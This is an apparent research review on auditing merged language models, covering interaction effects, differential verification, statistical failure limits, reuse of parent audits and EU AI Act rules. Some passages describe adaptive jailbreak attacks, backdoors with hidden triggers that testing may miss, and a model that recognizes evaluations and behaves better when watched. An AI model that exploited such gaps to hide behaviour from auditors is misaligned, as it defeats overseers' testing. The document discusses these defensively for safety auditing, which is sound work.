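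Each of these merges added only one skill to a base, so the study does not show what happens when two separately trained parents conflict. At full strength, a task-arithmetic merge of this kind is the specialist model, so the range rule can be tried on the Qwen results. The specialist failed the adaptive test on 36 per cent of requests, the base on 48 per cent and the merge on 28 per cent, which puts the merge outside its parents' range. However, the merge and the specialist differ by only four requests out of 50.

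Adaptive tests also need to put the same effort into attacking every model. When Ma and colleagues gave the attacker five times as many steps, the Qwen merge's failure rate rose from 28 to 40 per cent, while the Llama merge's stayed at 12. If the parents' auditors had used the longer search and the merge's auditor the shorter one, the Qwen merge would have looked safer than it was.

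## Can a measured difference limit how far behaviour has changed?

Tests cover only the inputs that someone tried. Auditors would therefore like to reason from a measured difference to a limit: if a merged model is close to an audited parent, its behaviour should be close too. Such limits come in three forms, which offer very different assurances:

- A worst-case limit holds for every input in a stated set, including inputs that nobody has tried.
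- An average-case limit describes the change on typical inputs and allows much larger changes on a few.
- A statistical limit says how often failures can occur on inputs drawn in a stated way, at a stated level of confidence.

### The recipe already fixes the distance to each parent

In a linear merge of two parents whose mixing weights add up to one,

θₘ − θ₁ = α₂(θ₂ − θ₁)

An equal merge is therefore always halfway between its parents in its weights. Measuring the distance can confirm that the maker followed the recipe, but it gives no information beyond the recipe and the parents' weights. The linear Gemma merge was equally far from both parents in its weights but behaved much more like the refuser.

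The new element in a merge is the interaction between the parents' changes. Take a toy model with two weights, a and b, whose output is f(a, b) = ab, and suppose any output above zero is harmful.

| Model | a | b | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Parent 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Parent 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Sum of both task vectors | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Equal average of the parents | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |

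The base and both parents pass every possible test, but both merges fail. Researchers have shown the same problem in real models, where parents that each passed safety tests produced an unsafe merge.

A second-order Taylor expansion shows where the harmful output comes from. Let g be the gradient of the output at the base, which gives the effect of a small change to each weight. Let H be the Hessian, the matrix that records how changing one weight alters the effect of changing another. Then

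f(θ₀ + λ₁τ₁ + λ₂τ₂) ≈ f(θ₀) + [λ₁g·τ₁ + ½λ₁²τ₁ᵀHτ₁] + [λ₂g·τ₂ + ½λ₂²τ₂ᵀHτ₂] + λ₁λ₂τ₁ᵀHτ₂

Each bracket depends on only one parent, so an auditor can measure it by adding only that parent's task vector to the base, scaled by its mixing strength. The last term, λ₁λ₂τ₁ᵀHτ₂, is the cross term between the two task vectors, and no test of a single parent includes it. In the toy model, the gradient at the base and both brackets are zero, so the whole output comes from the cross term, which is 1 for the sum and 0.25 for the average.

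The toy task vectors change different weights, so they are perpendicular (τ₁·τ₂ = 0), but τ₁ᵀHτ₂ is 1. Parents can therefore interfere even when their changes are perpendicular or affect different weights.

The same single-parent merges that improve the additive prediction of logits also isolate the interaction for a single input:

interaction = f(both parents) − f(parent 1 only) − f(parent 2 only) + f(base)

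A limit for all inputs is much harder to obtain. If H can stretch a vector by at most a factor of M, the cross term is no larger than λ₁λ₂M‖τ₁‖‖τ₂‖. The norms are easy to compute, but H changes with the input, so the auditor would need a value of M that holds for every input. The second-order expansion also leaves out higher-order terms, which may matter when the weight changes are large.

If the first-order terms were enough, there would be no interactions. Ortiz-Jimenez, Favero and Frossard (2023), in *Task Arithmetic in the Tangent Space*, tested this on CLIP, a family of models that match images with text. They fine-tuned CLIP separately on eight image tasks and added the task vectors together. For the smallest version of CLIP, the merged model averaged 71.4 per cent accuracy, while its first-order approximation averaged 57.1 per cent. The higher-order terms therefore affect accuracy,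 but the gap does not measure interaction alone, because the approximation also omits each parent's own second-order term.

### Worst-case limits

A simple worst-case calculation follows a difference through the network. Suppose the changed weights in layer i can create a difference of at most εᵢ, and the layer can stretch any difference that reaches it by a factor of at most Lᵢ. For a network with three layers, the final outputs then differ by at most

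ε₁L₂L₃ + ε₂L₃ + ε₃

Because these factors multiply, 32 layers that can each double a difference could together increase it by a factor of 2³², or about 4.3 billion. A difference of 0.001 before the first layer then gives a limit of 4.3 million at the output, which is useless for deciding whether the model's next token has changed. The actual change is probably far smaller, because it would reach the limit only if every layer doubled the difference. If each layer's factor could be limited to 1.1 instead of 2, the total factor would be only about 21.

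Differential verification tries to set tighter limits on the difference between two networks by analysing them together. Paulsen, Wang and Wang (2020), in *ReluDiff*, give the example of the functions 2.1x and 2x, where x is between −1 and 1. Analysed separately, their outputs lie between −2.1 and 2.1 and between −2 and 2, so the difference seems able to reach 4.1. But both functions receive the same x, so the difference is 0.1x and never exceeds 0.1. ReluDiff tracks such differences from neuron to neuron. It can prove that a network is equivalent to itself in under a second, which the general-purpose verification tools tested in the paper could not do.

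Paulsen and colleagues tested ReluDiff on 49 small networks, each with between 300 and 4,096 hidden neurons. Of these, 45 give advice on avoiding aircraft collisions, and the others recognize handwritten digits or human activities. Each network was compared with a copy whose weights had been cut from 32 bits to 16. ReluDiff proved that the two networks' outputs stayed within a chosen tolerance of each other in 745 of 842 problems, while no other tool proved this in more than 413.

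Even at this scale, ReluDiff could not solve every problem. In one set of 100 problems, every pixel of a digit image could change by up to 3 of 255 grey levels. ReluDiff solved all 100 on the network with 1,024 hidden neurons but only 22 on the one with 4,096.

*NeuroDiff* (Paulsen, Wang and colleagues, 2020) explains that much of the error comes from neurons whose input could be either positive or negative. The ReLU function in these neurons replaces negative numbers with zero, so the tool has to approximate their outputs, and the errors grow in later layers. NeuroDiff approximates the differences more closely and lets some of the errors cancel. In a small example, it narrowed the possible range of the output difference from [−3.11, 2.56] to [−1.65, 1.18]. It was up to 1,000 times faster than ReluDiff on the same 49 networks, and on the largest it could handle changes of up to 6 grey levels.

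Both evaluations used much smaller weight changes than a merge would make. Cutting a weight to 16 bits normally changes it by about 0.1 per cent or less, whereas Ritch found a difference of about 9 per cent between the base and chat versions of a typical Qwen3-1.7B weight matrix. In *Revisiting Differential Verification*, Teuber, Kern and colleagues (2024) used a newer tool, VeryDiff, to compare networks after pruning and sometimes further training. They warn that larger weight differences can reduce the advantage of analysing the networks together.

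They also show that two networks whose outputs differ only slightly can still make different decisions when two options are almost tied. For networks of this kind, proving that two of them always make the same top choice is coNP-complete, so no known method solves every case in polynomial time. Tracking differences did not help with this task and even slowed it down.

Teuber and colleagues therefore require the networks to agree only when the original is confident. If a model gives its top choice a probability of at least 0.9, that choice's logit exceeds every other by at least ln(0.9/0.1), or about 2.2. Proving that no logit moves by 1.1 or more would then guarantee that the second network makes the same choice. VeryDiff proved such agreement in 77 problems involving particle-physics networks, versus 18 for a leading general-purpose tool. For a merge, this approach could verify that the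 merged model keeps a parent's confident refusals but not its close decisions, and a chat answer may contain many of those.

Complete equivalence is also not usually the right goal for a merge, because the maker merges models to change their behaviour. An auditor would want to prove a narrower property, for example that the merged model still refuses every request the parent refused. Someone would have to define that property mathematically, including what counts as a harmful request.

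### Progress towards language models

Later work covers more kinds of network but does not provide the limit that a merge audit needs. *Knowledge Augmented Machine Learning with Applications in Autonomous Driving* (2022) describes work that extends ReluDiff's approach to recurrent networks, an older design for processing sequences. *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (2026) applies VeryDiff's technique to robustness.

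Transformers, the networks behind current language models, add operations that are harder to analyse. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) develops proofs for models from BERT-tiny to the scale of GPT-2. The proofs cover bounded neighbourhoods of particular inputs, such as a sentence and its paraphrases, and need approximations for several standard transformer operations. They concern findings about a single model rather than the difference between two.

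*BlockCert* (2025) uses a layer-by-layer limit to compare TinyLlama, a 1.1-billion-parameter chat model, with a reconstructed copy. The general theorem has a computer-checked proof, but applying it to TinyLlama relies on errors measured on sample inputs and on an assumption about how much each layer can amplify a difference, so the paper does not claim a guarantee for all inputs. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) instead approximates a transformer with a simpler machine that is easier to verify, but its formal guarantees cover only a restricted transformer architecture.

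Facts about the weights are easier to prove. In *Fine-Tuning Integrity*, Shang, Yu and Chen (2026) designed cryptographic proofs that a weight change stays within a stated limit on its norm, its rank or the number of weights changed, without revealing the weights. They tried a prototype on GPT-2. A maker who had merged two secret rank-16 adapters by adding their products could use the rank proof to show that the change to each matrix has rank at most 32. Shang and colleagues say that such proofs do not guarantee good behaviour.

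Their norm proof also appears weaker than they state. It multiplies the weight change by lists of random plus and minus signs, adds up each result and accepts the change if every total is below a threshold. With a norm limit of 1 and an error probability of 1 per cent, their formulas give a threshold of about 4.06. Changing a single weight by 4 would always produce totals of 4 or −4 and pass, although their theorem limits the norm of an accepted change to about 1.34.

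### How close merging comes to simple addition

The evidence is more encouraging for typical inputs. Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *On the Emergence of Cross-Task Linearity in Pretraining-Finetuning Paradigm*, merged pairs of models that had started from the same pretrained checkpoint but learned different tasks. They found that the merged model's activations were often close to the weighted average of its parents' activations:

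fₗ(αθ₁ + (1 − α)θ₂) ≈ αfₗ(θ₁) + (1 − α)fₗ(θ₂)

Here fₗ stands for the activations at layer l. Zhou and colleagues call this property cross-task linearity. If it holds at the last layer, it justifies the additive prediction of a merged model's logits.

They found the property in several kinds of image classifier and in T5, a text model. The merged model's activations had a cosine close to 1 with the average of the parents' activations, and a similar length. The parents' own activations were usually much less alike, so similarity among the models does not fully explain the match. Separately, *SyMerge* (2024) paired a scene-recognition model with seven other image models and found high cosines at every mixing weight tested, from 0.1 to 0.9.

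Zhou and colleagues also found, using a small image classifier, that longer pretraining made the property stronger, as did fine-tuning on data that resembled the pretraining data. The length of fine-tuning and the similarity of the two fine-tuning tasks mattered less. Their attempt at a theory links the property to parents whose weights are close together, in a region where small weight changes have little effect on the error.

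Behaviour can change in important ways even when the cosine is high. At a cosine of 0.99, the part of the merged activation perpendicular to the prediction is about 14 per cent as long as the whole activation. In the distillation experiment by Yu and colleagues, training changed a student's activations by only 7 to 12 per cent, yet its average mathematics score rose by 15 points. An average over ordinary inputs can also hide a large error on a few prompts.

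Even a perfectly additive merge can lose a safeguard. If one parent favours refusing a request by 2 logits and the other favours complying by 3, their average favours complying by 0.5.

An auditor would learn more from a property that Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues call weight disentanglement. It requires each parent's change to affect only the inputs that belong to that parent's task:

- On inputs from parent 1's task, the merged model behaves like the base with only λ₁τ₁ added.
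- On inputs from parent 2's task, it behaves like the base with only λ₂τ₂ added.
- On all other inputs, it behaves like the base.

*Understanding and Enforcing Weight Disentanglement in Task Arithmetic* (2026) also requires the merged model to behave like the base outside both tasks. If a merge met these conditions exactly, separate tests of the base and of each parent at its mixing strength would cover every input. The parents' existing audits might still not apply, because the auditors tested the parents at full strength.

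Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues measured how far CLIP departs from this ideal by counting how often the merged model's answer differed from that of the base model with only the relevant parent's task vector added. The answers rarely differed at low mixing strengths, but often did when both task vectors had strengths above 1. Networks with random weights lacked the property, so it seems to come from pretraining.

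Adding task vectors also reduced accuracy in practice. With all eight added at the best common strength, the smallest CLIP model kept an average of 76.5 per cent of the specialists' accuracy, and the largest kept 88.8 per cent. Ilharco and colleagues had reported 98.9 per cent for pairs of image tasks, so a good result with two parents does not show that a merge of eight will work as well.

The parents cannot interact in the first-order version of the smallest model, but it still kept only 81.9 per cent of the accuracy of its own single-task versions. Removing interactions is therefore not enough to preserve each parent's behaviour, because one parent's change can still affect the other parents' inputs, and mixing may weaken each change.

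Language models are unlikely to satisfy the conditions for weight disentanglement, because their tasks overlap. Safety training, for example, should affect any conversation that becomes harmful, including one about mathematics or code. The Gemma grader and refuser both learned to respond to harmful prompts, but in incompatible ways.

Zhou and colleagues argue that weight disentanglement roughly follows from cross-task linearity. Their theorem shows that the merged model's output is approximately the sum of a contribution from each parent and one from the base. But an auditor needs to know that a parent's contribution disappears outside that parent's task, which the theorem does not show. For an equal merge of two parents, the theorem also uses each parent's task vector at 1.5 times its full strength, which an ordinary audit would not have tested.

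### Is a merge with the base at least as safe as the base?

Some merges combine a base model with its own instruction-tuned version, which developers have trained to follow instructions and behave safely. *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* (Hu, Minixhofer and Collier, 2025) uses such merges to reduce the overconfidence that instruction tuning causes. Hu and colleagues call the public base model a "safety floor". They argue that because anyone can already download it, a merge adds no new risk and is "inherently at least as safe as the base model alone".

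They tested this with nine merges in each of two model families, increasing the instruction-tuned model's share, λ, from 0.1 to 0.9. ToxiGen is a test about toxic text, and higher scores on it are safer. WMDP measures hazardous knowledge, so lower scores are safer.

| Model (scores in %, from Hu, Minixhofer and Collier) | Gemma 3 12B: ToxiGen | Gemma 3 12B: WMDP | Qwen2.5 7B: ToxiGen | Qwen2.5 7B: WMDP |
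|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 43.2 | 56.2 | 60.3 | 60.8 |
| λ = 0.1 | 43.2 | 57.2 | 59.3 | 60.8 |
| λ = 0.5 | 43.3 | 58.8 | 58.5 | 62.1 |
| λ = 0.7 | 54.6 | 58.5 | 58.3 | 62.5 |
| λ = 0.9 | 58.2 | 58.3 | 58.1 | 62.1 |
| Instruction-tuned | 86.4 | 56.4 | 82.8 | 58.4 |

The results do not support the word "inherently". All nine Qwen merges scored below the base on ToxiGen, by 1.0 to 2.5 points. All nine Gemma merges showed more hazardous knowledge than either parent, exceeding the base by 1.0 to 2.6 points. These differences are small and could be partly chance. The nine merges in each family also share the same parents and questions, so their results are not independent. But the scores contradict the claim that no merge scored as less safe than the base.

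The paper's main finding is a further reason for doubt. On MMLU-Pro, a test of expert knowledge, the Gemma base scored 42.4 per cent and the instruction-tuned model 39.8, while an equal merge of the two scored 44.1. If a merge can exceed both parents in useful knowledge, it can plausibly exceed them in hazardous knowledge too. Similarly, in the toy model, averaging two parents that each output zero produces a model that outputs 0.25.

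A merge can also be more useful than the base to someone who wants to cause harm. On an instruction-following test, the Gemma base scored 19.4 per cent, the merge at λ = 0.9 scored 76.2 and the instruction-tuned model scored 77.1. But that merge has lost about 65 per cent of the improvement on ToxiGen, and the corresponding Qwen merge has lost all of it.

Neither safety test measures whether the model refuses harmful requests. The software that Hu, Minixhofer and Collier used normally runs ToxiGen by asking whether a statement is hateful, which tests whether a model can recognize toxic text rather than whether it avoids writing it. The Gemma base and its first three merges all scored 43.2, as expected if they gave the same answer to every question.

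The argument is more convincing when limited to determined attackers. Anyone who can download both parents can make the merge on a laptop, so publishing it may add little risk from such attackers. The argument applies less to ordinary users, who may receive the merge in a product and expect it to be as safe as the instruction-tuned model. Hu, Minixhofer and Collier themselves advise thorough safety testing before deploying such a merge.

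### What a test without failures shows

Statistical limits make no assumptions about the network. If a model fails on a share p of inputs, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent samples is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5 per cent gives the 95 per cent upper limit on the failure rate:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

If 3,000 independent samples contain no failures, the failure rate is below about 0.1 per cent with 95 per cent confidence, by an approximation statisticians call the rule of three. A service with a million similar conversations a day could still have up to about 1,000 failures daily.

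The limit applies only to the distribution from which the auditor drew the samples. If the samples are ordinary English questions, it does not cover German questions, users who are trying to cause a failure, or a backdoor whose trigger is absent from the samples. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, someone can build a model that differs from the original on inputs that no feasible amount of testing would find.

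Testing several merges also weakens the limit. Suppose a company makes 20 merges, tests them all and ships one that had no failures. The more merges it tests, the more likely a poor one is to pass by luck. A Bonferroni correction solves this, but raises the number of samples each merge needs for a limit of 0.1 per cent from about 3,000 to about 6,000. The company could instead choose a merge first and then test it on new samples.

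Eamaz and Soltanalian (2026), in *Behavioral Capacity Certificates for Quantized Language Models*, use the same formula to put an upper limit on how often a change to a model affects its loss on new text. They can also prove that removing certain weights from the output head (the last part of a language model), or reversing their signs, will not change the prediction on a given set of texts when the top token's score is far enough ahead of the others. They then use independent samples to put an upper limit on how often any permitted combination of these edits changes a prediction on new text. They applied this to OLMoE-1B-7B and SmolLM2-1.7B.

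Their calculation is manageable because most of these edits do not change the earlier layers. Eamaz and Soltanalian point out that checking the layers of an ordinary network separately is not valid, because a change in one layer alters the inputs to the next. A merge usually changes every layer, so an auditor could use their sampling step but could not rely on unchanged earlier layers to simplify the calculation.

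The auditor can also apply the rule of three directly to differences in behaviour. Call a failure new if the merged model fails on a prompt that its parent handles correctly. Then, for the same distribution of prompts,

merged model's failure rate ≤ parent's failure rate + rate of new failures

If separate tests limit each rate on the right to 0.1 per cent, the merged model's failure rate is at most 0.2 per cent, with at least 90 per cent confidence. Grading 3,000 of the merged model's answers and finding no failures would give a tighter limit of 0.1 per cent, with 95 per cent confidence. The comparison therefore saves work only when finding differences is easier than grading answers, for example when many of the two models' answers are identical.

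## How much of the parents' audits can be reused?

A library of 100 audited models contains 100 × 99 / 2 = 4,950 pairs to merge. Trying nine mixing weights and four merging methods on each pair gives 178,200 possible merges, and there are another 161,700 ways to choose three parents. If a full audit took one person 40 hours (an invented figure), auditing one merge of every pair would take 198,000 hours, or about 110 working years.

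An auditor can decompose a parent's task vector or store its test answers once, then reuse the results for every later merge involving that parent. Any work that requires running the merged model has to be repeated for each merge.

Suppose a full audit costs F, a comparison with the parents costs d, and a share q of merges look suspicious enough in the comparison to need the full audit anyway. The average cost per merge is then

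d + qF

If comparing a merged model with its parents costs a tenth as much as a full audit, and 40 per cent of merged models then get a full audit as well, the average cost per model is half that of a full audit. If more than 90 per cent get one, comparing first costs more than fully auditing every model. This calculation leaves out the harm from problems that the comparison misses, which may matter more than the savings.

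### Which findings carry over

| Part of a parent's audit | Its status after a merge | What the auditor still has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Records of training data and licences | Still true | Combine the parents' records and look for conflicts |
| Test prompts and known backdoor triggers | Still usable | Run them on the merged model |
| Measured behaviour, such as a refusal rate | A prediction | Check it with a paired test |
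| Explanations of how the model works inside | A hypothesis | Repeat the experiments that supported it |
| Claims that a behaviour is absent | Unsupported | Collect new evidence |

Records of how a parent was trained and licensed still apply to the merged model, because merging can't change those facts. If one parent's licence forbids commercial use, the maker of the merge has to deal with that restriction. If a parent's training data contained benchmark questions, the merged model's score on that benchmark is suspect too. But merging can change behaviour, so auditors have to test whether the merged model can recite a private document from that data.

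The behaviours measured in a parent's audit can predict the merged model's behaviour well or badly. In the Gemma merge, the refuser's audit would have predicted the linear merge's refusals fairly well, but the grader's audit would have predicted its grading very poorly.

Finding that a parent does something harmful is more useful than finding that it doesn't. If the parents' auditors found a backdoor, the new auditor should assume that the merged model has it until tests with the known trigger suggest otherwise. If they found none, the merged model may still fail because of an interaction between the parents, as in the toy model whose parents both passed every possible test.

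Barez and colleagues warn that an explanation of a model's internals that was confirmed at one checkpoint, a saved version of the model during training, may not hold at another. The parts of a network that carry out an algorithm can change while the algorithm stays the same. Features also drift during training, which can produce false differences in model diffing. This evidence concerns successive versions of one model, but there is little reason to expect explanations to hold up better after a merge.

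Barez and colleagues also discuss the straight path between two models' weights, where a linear merge lies. The two models may work differently even if the error stays low along the whole path. So low error along the path, which makes merging possible, doesn't justify reusing an explanation of either parent for the merged model.

### Why software testers can skip tests

Programmers face a similar problem whenever they change a large program and have to decide which of the old tests to run again. In regression test selection, a tool records which parts of the program each test uses, then selects the tests that use a changed part.

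Suppose an online shop's software has 1,000 tests, and a programmer changes only the function that calculates shipping. If 150 tests use that function, the other 850 should give the same results as before. If the program is deterministic and nothing else has changed, such as a database or a library, skipping those 850 is safe in the strict sense that none of them could have revealed a fault caused by the edit.

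For most merged language models, the same rule selects every test. In an ordinary dense model, each token passes through every layer, and each layer uses its full weight matrices, so a merge that alters most weights affects the computation behind every answer. Changing only a few layers doesn't help much, because every token still passes through them.

Parts of a parent's audit can still be reused when a merge leaves some of the computation unchanged. If a service switches on an adapter only for medical questions, the old model still handles all other requests, and the old audit still covers them. A mixture-of-experts model sends each token to a few of its many subnetworks, called experts. If a merge changed only certain experts and no token in a conversation reached them, the computation for that conversation is the same as before. If a merge changes only the upper half of the layers, the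 activations in the lower half stay identical on the same text, so an auditor can reuse measurements taken there.

For other merges, the better analogy is test prioritization, in which programmers keep all the tests but run the ones most likely to fail first. Comparing weights and activations can help an auditor decide which tests to run first, but not which to leave out.

### A staged audit of one merge

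Suppose a company combines a chat model and a coding model, both fine-tuned from the same 7-billion-parameter base, in equal parts. It then adds a rank-16 adapter for medical questions, trained on the base, at full strength:

θₘ = θ₀ + 0.5τ₁ + 0.5τ₂ + sBA

Here s is the adapter's scaling factor. The auditor has full reports on all three parents, along with their saved answers.

Nobody appears to have published an audit like this one. The results below are invented for illustration. The costs in the table are published figures or simple calculations from them, but most come from comparisons that did not involve merges.

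| Stage | Cost | What it can rule out | What should trigger a full audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Recipe check | About 60 GB of downloads and no GPU | Undeclared changes to the weights | A residual that nobody can explain |
| 2. Norms and ranks | No published total, but no prompts needed | No behaviour | A backdoor alarm on any parent |
| 3. Activations and logits | About 30,000 tokens per model for the logits | Large, widespread shifts on the kinds of text sampled | Unexplained changes on many unrelated topics |
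| 4. Paired tests | About 780 to 4,900 prompts per behaviour | Increases in failures above a chosen size, on similar prompts | A confirmed safety failure that the earlier stages gave no sign of |
| 5. Open-ended search | About nine cents per hypothesis | Nothing | A confirmed harmful behaviour that no parent has |

In the recipe check, the auditor rebuilds the merge and finds a residual in the attention matrices. The residual equals the adapter's product BA exactly, because the auditor used s = 1. The adapter's settings are α = 32 and rank 16, so s should be 32/16 = 2. With s = 2, only rounding error remains.

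Next, the auditor finds that the coding parent's task vector is three times as long as the chat parent's and nearly perpendicular to it. Their combined change therefore has a cosine of 0.95 with the coding parent's vector and 0.32 with the chat parent's, which is a reason to test the chat parent's refusals first. A backdoor detector calibrated for the base and rank does not flag the adapter, but the auditor gives this result little weight because a backdoor could use a kind of trigger that the detector was not trained on.

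The logit comparison is cheap. A model with 7 billion weights needs about two arithmetic operations per weight for each token, so 30,000 tokens take

2 × 7×10⁹ × 30,000 = 4.2×10¹⁴ operations

A data-centre GPU can do this in a few seconds once the model has loaded. Training a crosscoder would take far longer. If the time to collect activations grows with model size, the published figure for Gemma 2 2B implies more than 100 GPU-hours for a single layer of the base, the three parents and the merge. The auditor trains one only if simpler explanations don't account for a change.

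On ordinary web text, the parents' logit changes predict the merged model's logit changes well. On harmful requests about code, the tokens that usually begin a refusal have logits 2 lower than predicted, which cuts their odds to about a seventh of the expected value. The merged model may still refuse nearly every time, so this gap doesn't establish a failure, but the next stage of the audit should focus on these requests.

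The parents' audits covered 40 behaviours. Detecting a rise in failures from 1 to 2 per cent, with a strict correction for the number of tests, could take 4,900 prompts per behaviour, or 196,000 in all. Comparing the merged model with the most relevant parent on each behaviour would normally mean generating 392,000 answers, one from each model for every prompt. Reusing the parents' saved answers halves the number to generate, provided that the same grader marks all the answers.

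The paired tests confirm the warning. The merged model complies with 4 per cent of harmful coding requests, compared with 1 per cent for the chat parent. Because the logits had already shown a difference in this area, the auditor limits the full audit to refusals and includes attacks that adapt to the model. A similar failure in an area that had looked normal would be more serious, because the auditor could no longer rely on the screening to identify safe areas.

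Finally, the auditor has language models propose and check 100 differences between the merged model and each parent, which costs about $27. One of these differences holds up on new prompts. When a medical question asks for the answer as a table or a short program, the merged model sometimes gives drug doses without units. No parent does this, and none of the 40 old tests combined medicine with code. The auditor orders a full audit.

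To find the cause, the auditor can build eight models: the base, the base with each parent's change alone, the base with each of the three pairs of changes, and the full merge. If the missing units appear only when both the coding task vector and the adapter are present, those two interact. Building the models takes only arithmetic, but testing all eight takes a lot of work, so it makes sense to wait until there is a specific problem to investigate.

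Even if every stage had gone well, the auditor would still have needed new adaptive attacks and a new search for backdoors, because both concern behaviour that the parents' auditors had reported as absent. It is also unclear where to set the procedure's triggers. Researchers could find out by planting problems in some merges, giving the merges to auditors with and without the staged procedure, and counting how many problems each group misses.

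### European rules on modified models

Recital 109 of the EU's AI Act seems to support auditing only the difference. The recital, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, states that after someone modifies or fine-tunes a model, the provider's obligations "should be limited to that modification or fine-tuning". For example, the provider could add information about the changes and the new training data to the existing documentation.

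The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) apply this limit to the technical documentation, the copyright policy and the public summary of training data. They do not apply it to the risk assessments that the Act requires for models with systemic risk, its term for the most capable models. Anyone who modifies such a model enough to become its provider takes on the obligations for systemic-risk models, which include notifying the Commission.

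In the Commission's view, a modifier becomes a provider only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Its indicative criterion is that the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. For a model with 7 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens, the Commission's approximation gives

6 × 7×10⁹ × 1.5×10¹³ = 6.3×10²³ operations

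A third of that is 2.1×10²³ operations. Computing the merge in the staged audit takes roughly 10¹¹, about a trillion times fewer, and requires no training.

The Commission chose this threshold because it expects a modification that uses so much compute to change the model significantly. But a modification can use little compute and still change what a model can do. The Gemma merges lost the grader's skill without any further training.

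A merge could still qualify under the more general test of significant change, since the European Commission says it will always need to assess individual cases. The Commission's *General FAQ* gives less support to this reading, because it says modifiers become providers "specifically when" they exceed one-third. Neither document is legally binding.

It is not obvious who is responsible for a modified model below the threshold. Lawyers at Orrick conclude in *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) that the original provider implicitly remains responsible for compliance, even if someone else made the change. They see an exception when the modifier markets the model under its own name or trademark. A company that sells a merge under a new name would therefore be responsible under this exception but not under the one-third criterion. If the original providers do remain responsible, a merge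 may have several responsible providers.

Companies that merge their own models face a different rule. The Commission lists weight merging among the techniques that make it hard to tell one model from another, so it treats everything a provider does after the main pre-training run as part of the same model's lifecycle. The company doesn't have to start over as if the merged model were new, but it must keep its documentation current and, for a systemic-risk model, keep assessing the risks.

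A merge can also change a model's legal category. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its cumulative training compute exceeds 10²⁵ operations, and the Commission includes the compute used to train all the weights that went into a merge. Suppose a company spends 9.0×10²⁴ operations pre-training a model and 0.6×10²⁴ on each of two fine-tunes, then merges them. Each parent's total is 9.6×10²⁴, which is below the threshold. The Commission doesn't explain how to count shared pre-training, but even if it counts only once, the merge exceeds the threshold with a total of 10.2×10²⁴.

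The one-third criterion appears unchanged as of December 2026, but the Commission can now enforce the obligations around it. Its powers to evaluate models, restrict market access and impose fines took effect on 2 August (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator, sent providers its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

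The summary of the 2026 amendments in Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) mentions later deadlines for high-risk systems but nothing about modified general-purpose models. The criterion may not last, though, since an internal note described in LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) lists a review of compute thresholds among the Commission's priorities for the year. CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act* describes a separate AI Office FAQ, in which obligations may change depending on how much a model is modified and who controls the resulting system. Such a rule could suit merges better than a count of training operations.

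The EU's voluntary code of practice comes closer to allowing the reuse of an audit. According to an encyclopedia article, *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, companies that have signed the code can skip independent external evaluation if they show that a model is "similarly safe" to one that already complies. Comparable benchmark scores are part of the case. For a merge, such scores would be weak evidence on their own, because merges that Ma and colleagues tested could look similar on fixed requests and still differ widely under adaptive attack.

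### How developers use comparisons

Developers have used earlier versions of their models both to direct safety tests and to justify doing fewer. For Anthropic's September 2025 system card on Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, researchers directed tests by comparing the model's internal features early and late in post-training, the stage that turns a pre-trained model into an assistant. On prompts designed to reveal misaligned behaviour, some of the features that grew most responded to fake or suspicious content, which suggested that the model was getting better at recognizing tests. When the researchers suppressed such features, the model misbehaved more often in some tests.

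This comparison created more work because the researchers could no longer accept the good test scores without further checks. It also suggests checking whether a parent of a merged model recognizes tests unusually well. The merged model may inherit that ability, and its paired test results would then look better than its behaviour in use.

In Anthropic's August 2025 addendum on Claude Opus 4.1, comparing the model with Opus 4 reduced the required tests. Anthropic's safety policy at the time required a comprehensive assessment only if a model was "notably more capable" than the last one assessed. That meant at least four times as much effective compute, or six months' worth of fine-tuning and similar improvements. Opus 4.1 met neither condition, so the policy required no new comprehensive assessment, and Anthropic voluntarily ran a smaller set of tests.

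Anthropic's conditions measured the effort that went into a change, as the Commission's one-third criterion does. Both are reasonable for a developer that keeps training one model, but merging two very different parents takes almost no effort by either measure. A company that applied such a rule to merges would skip the full assessment nearly every time, however much the model's behaviour had changed.
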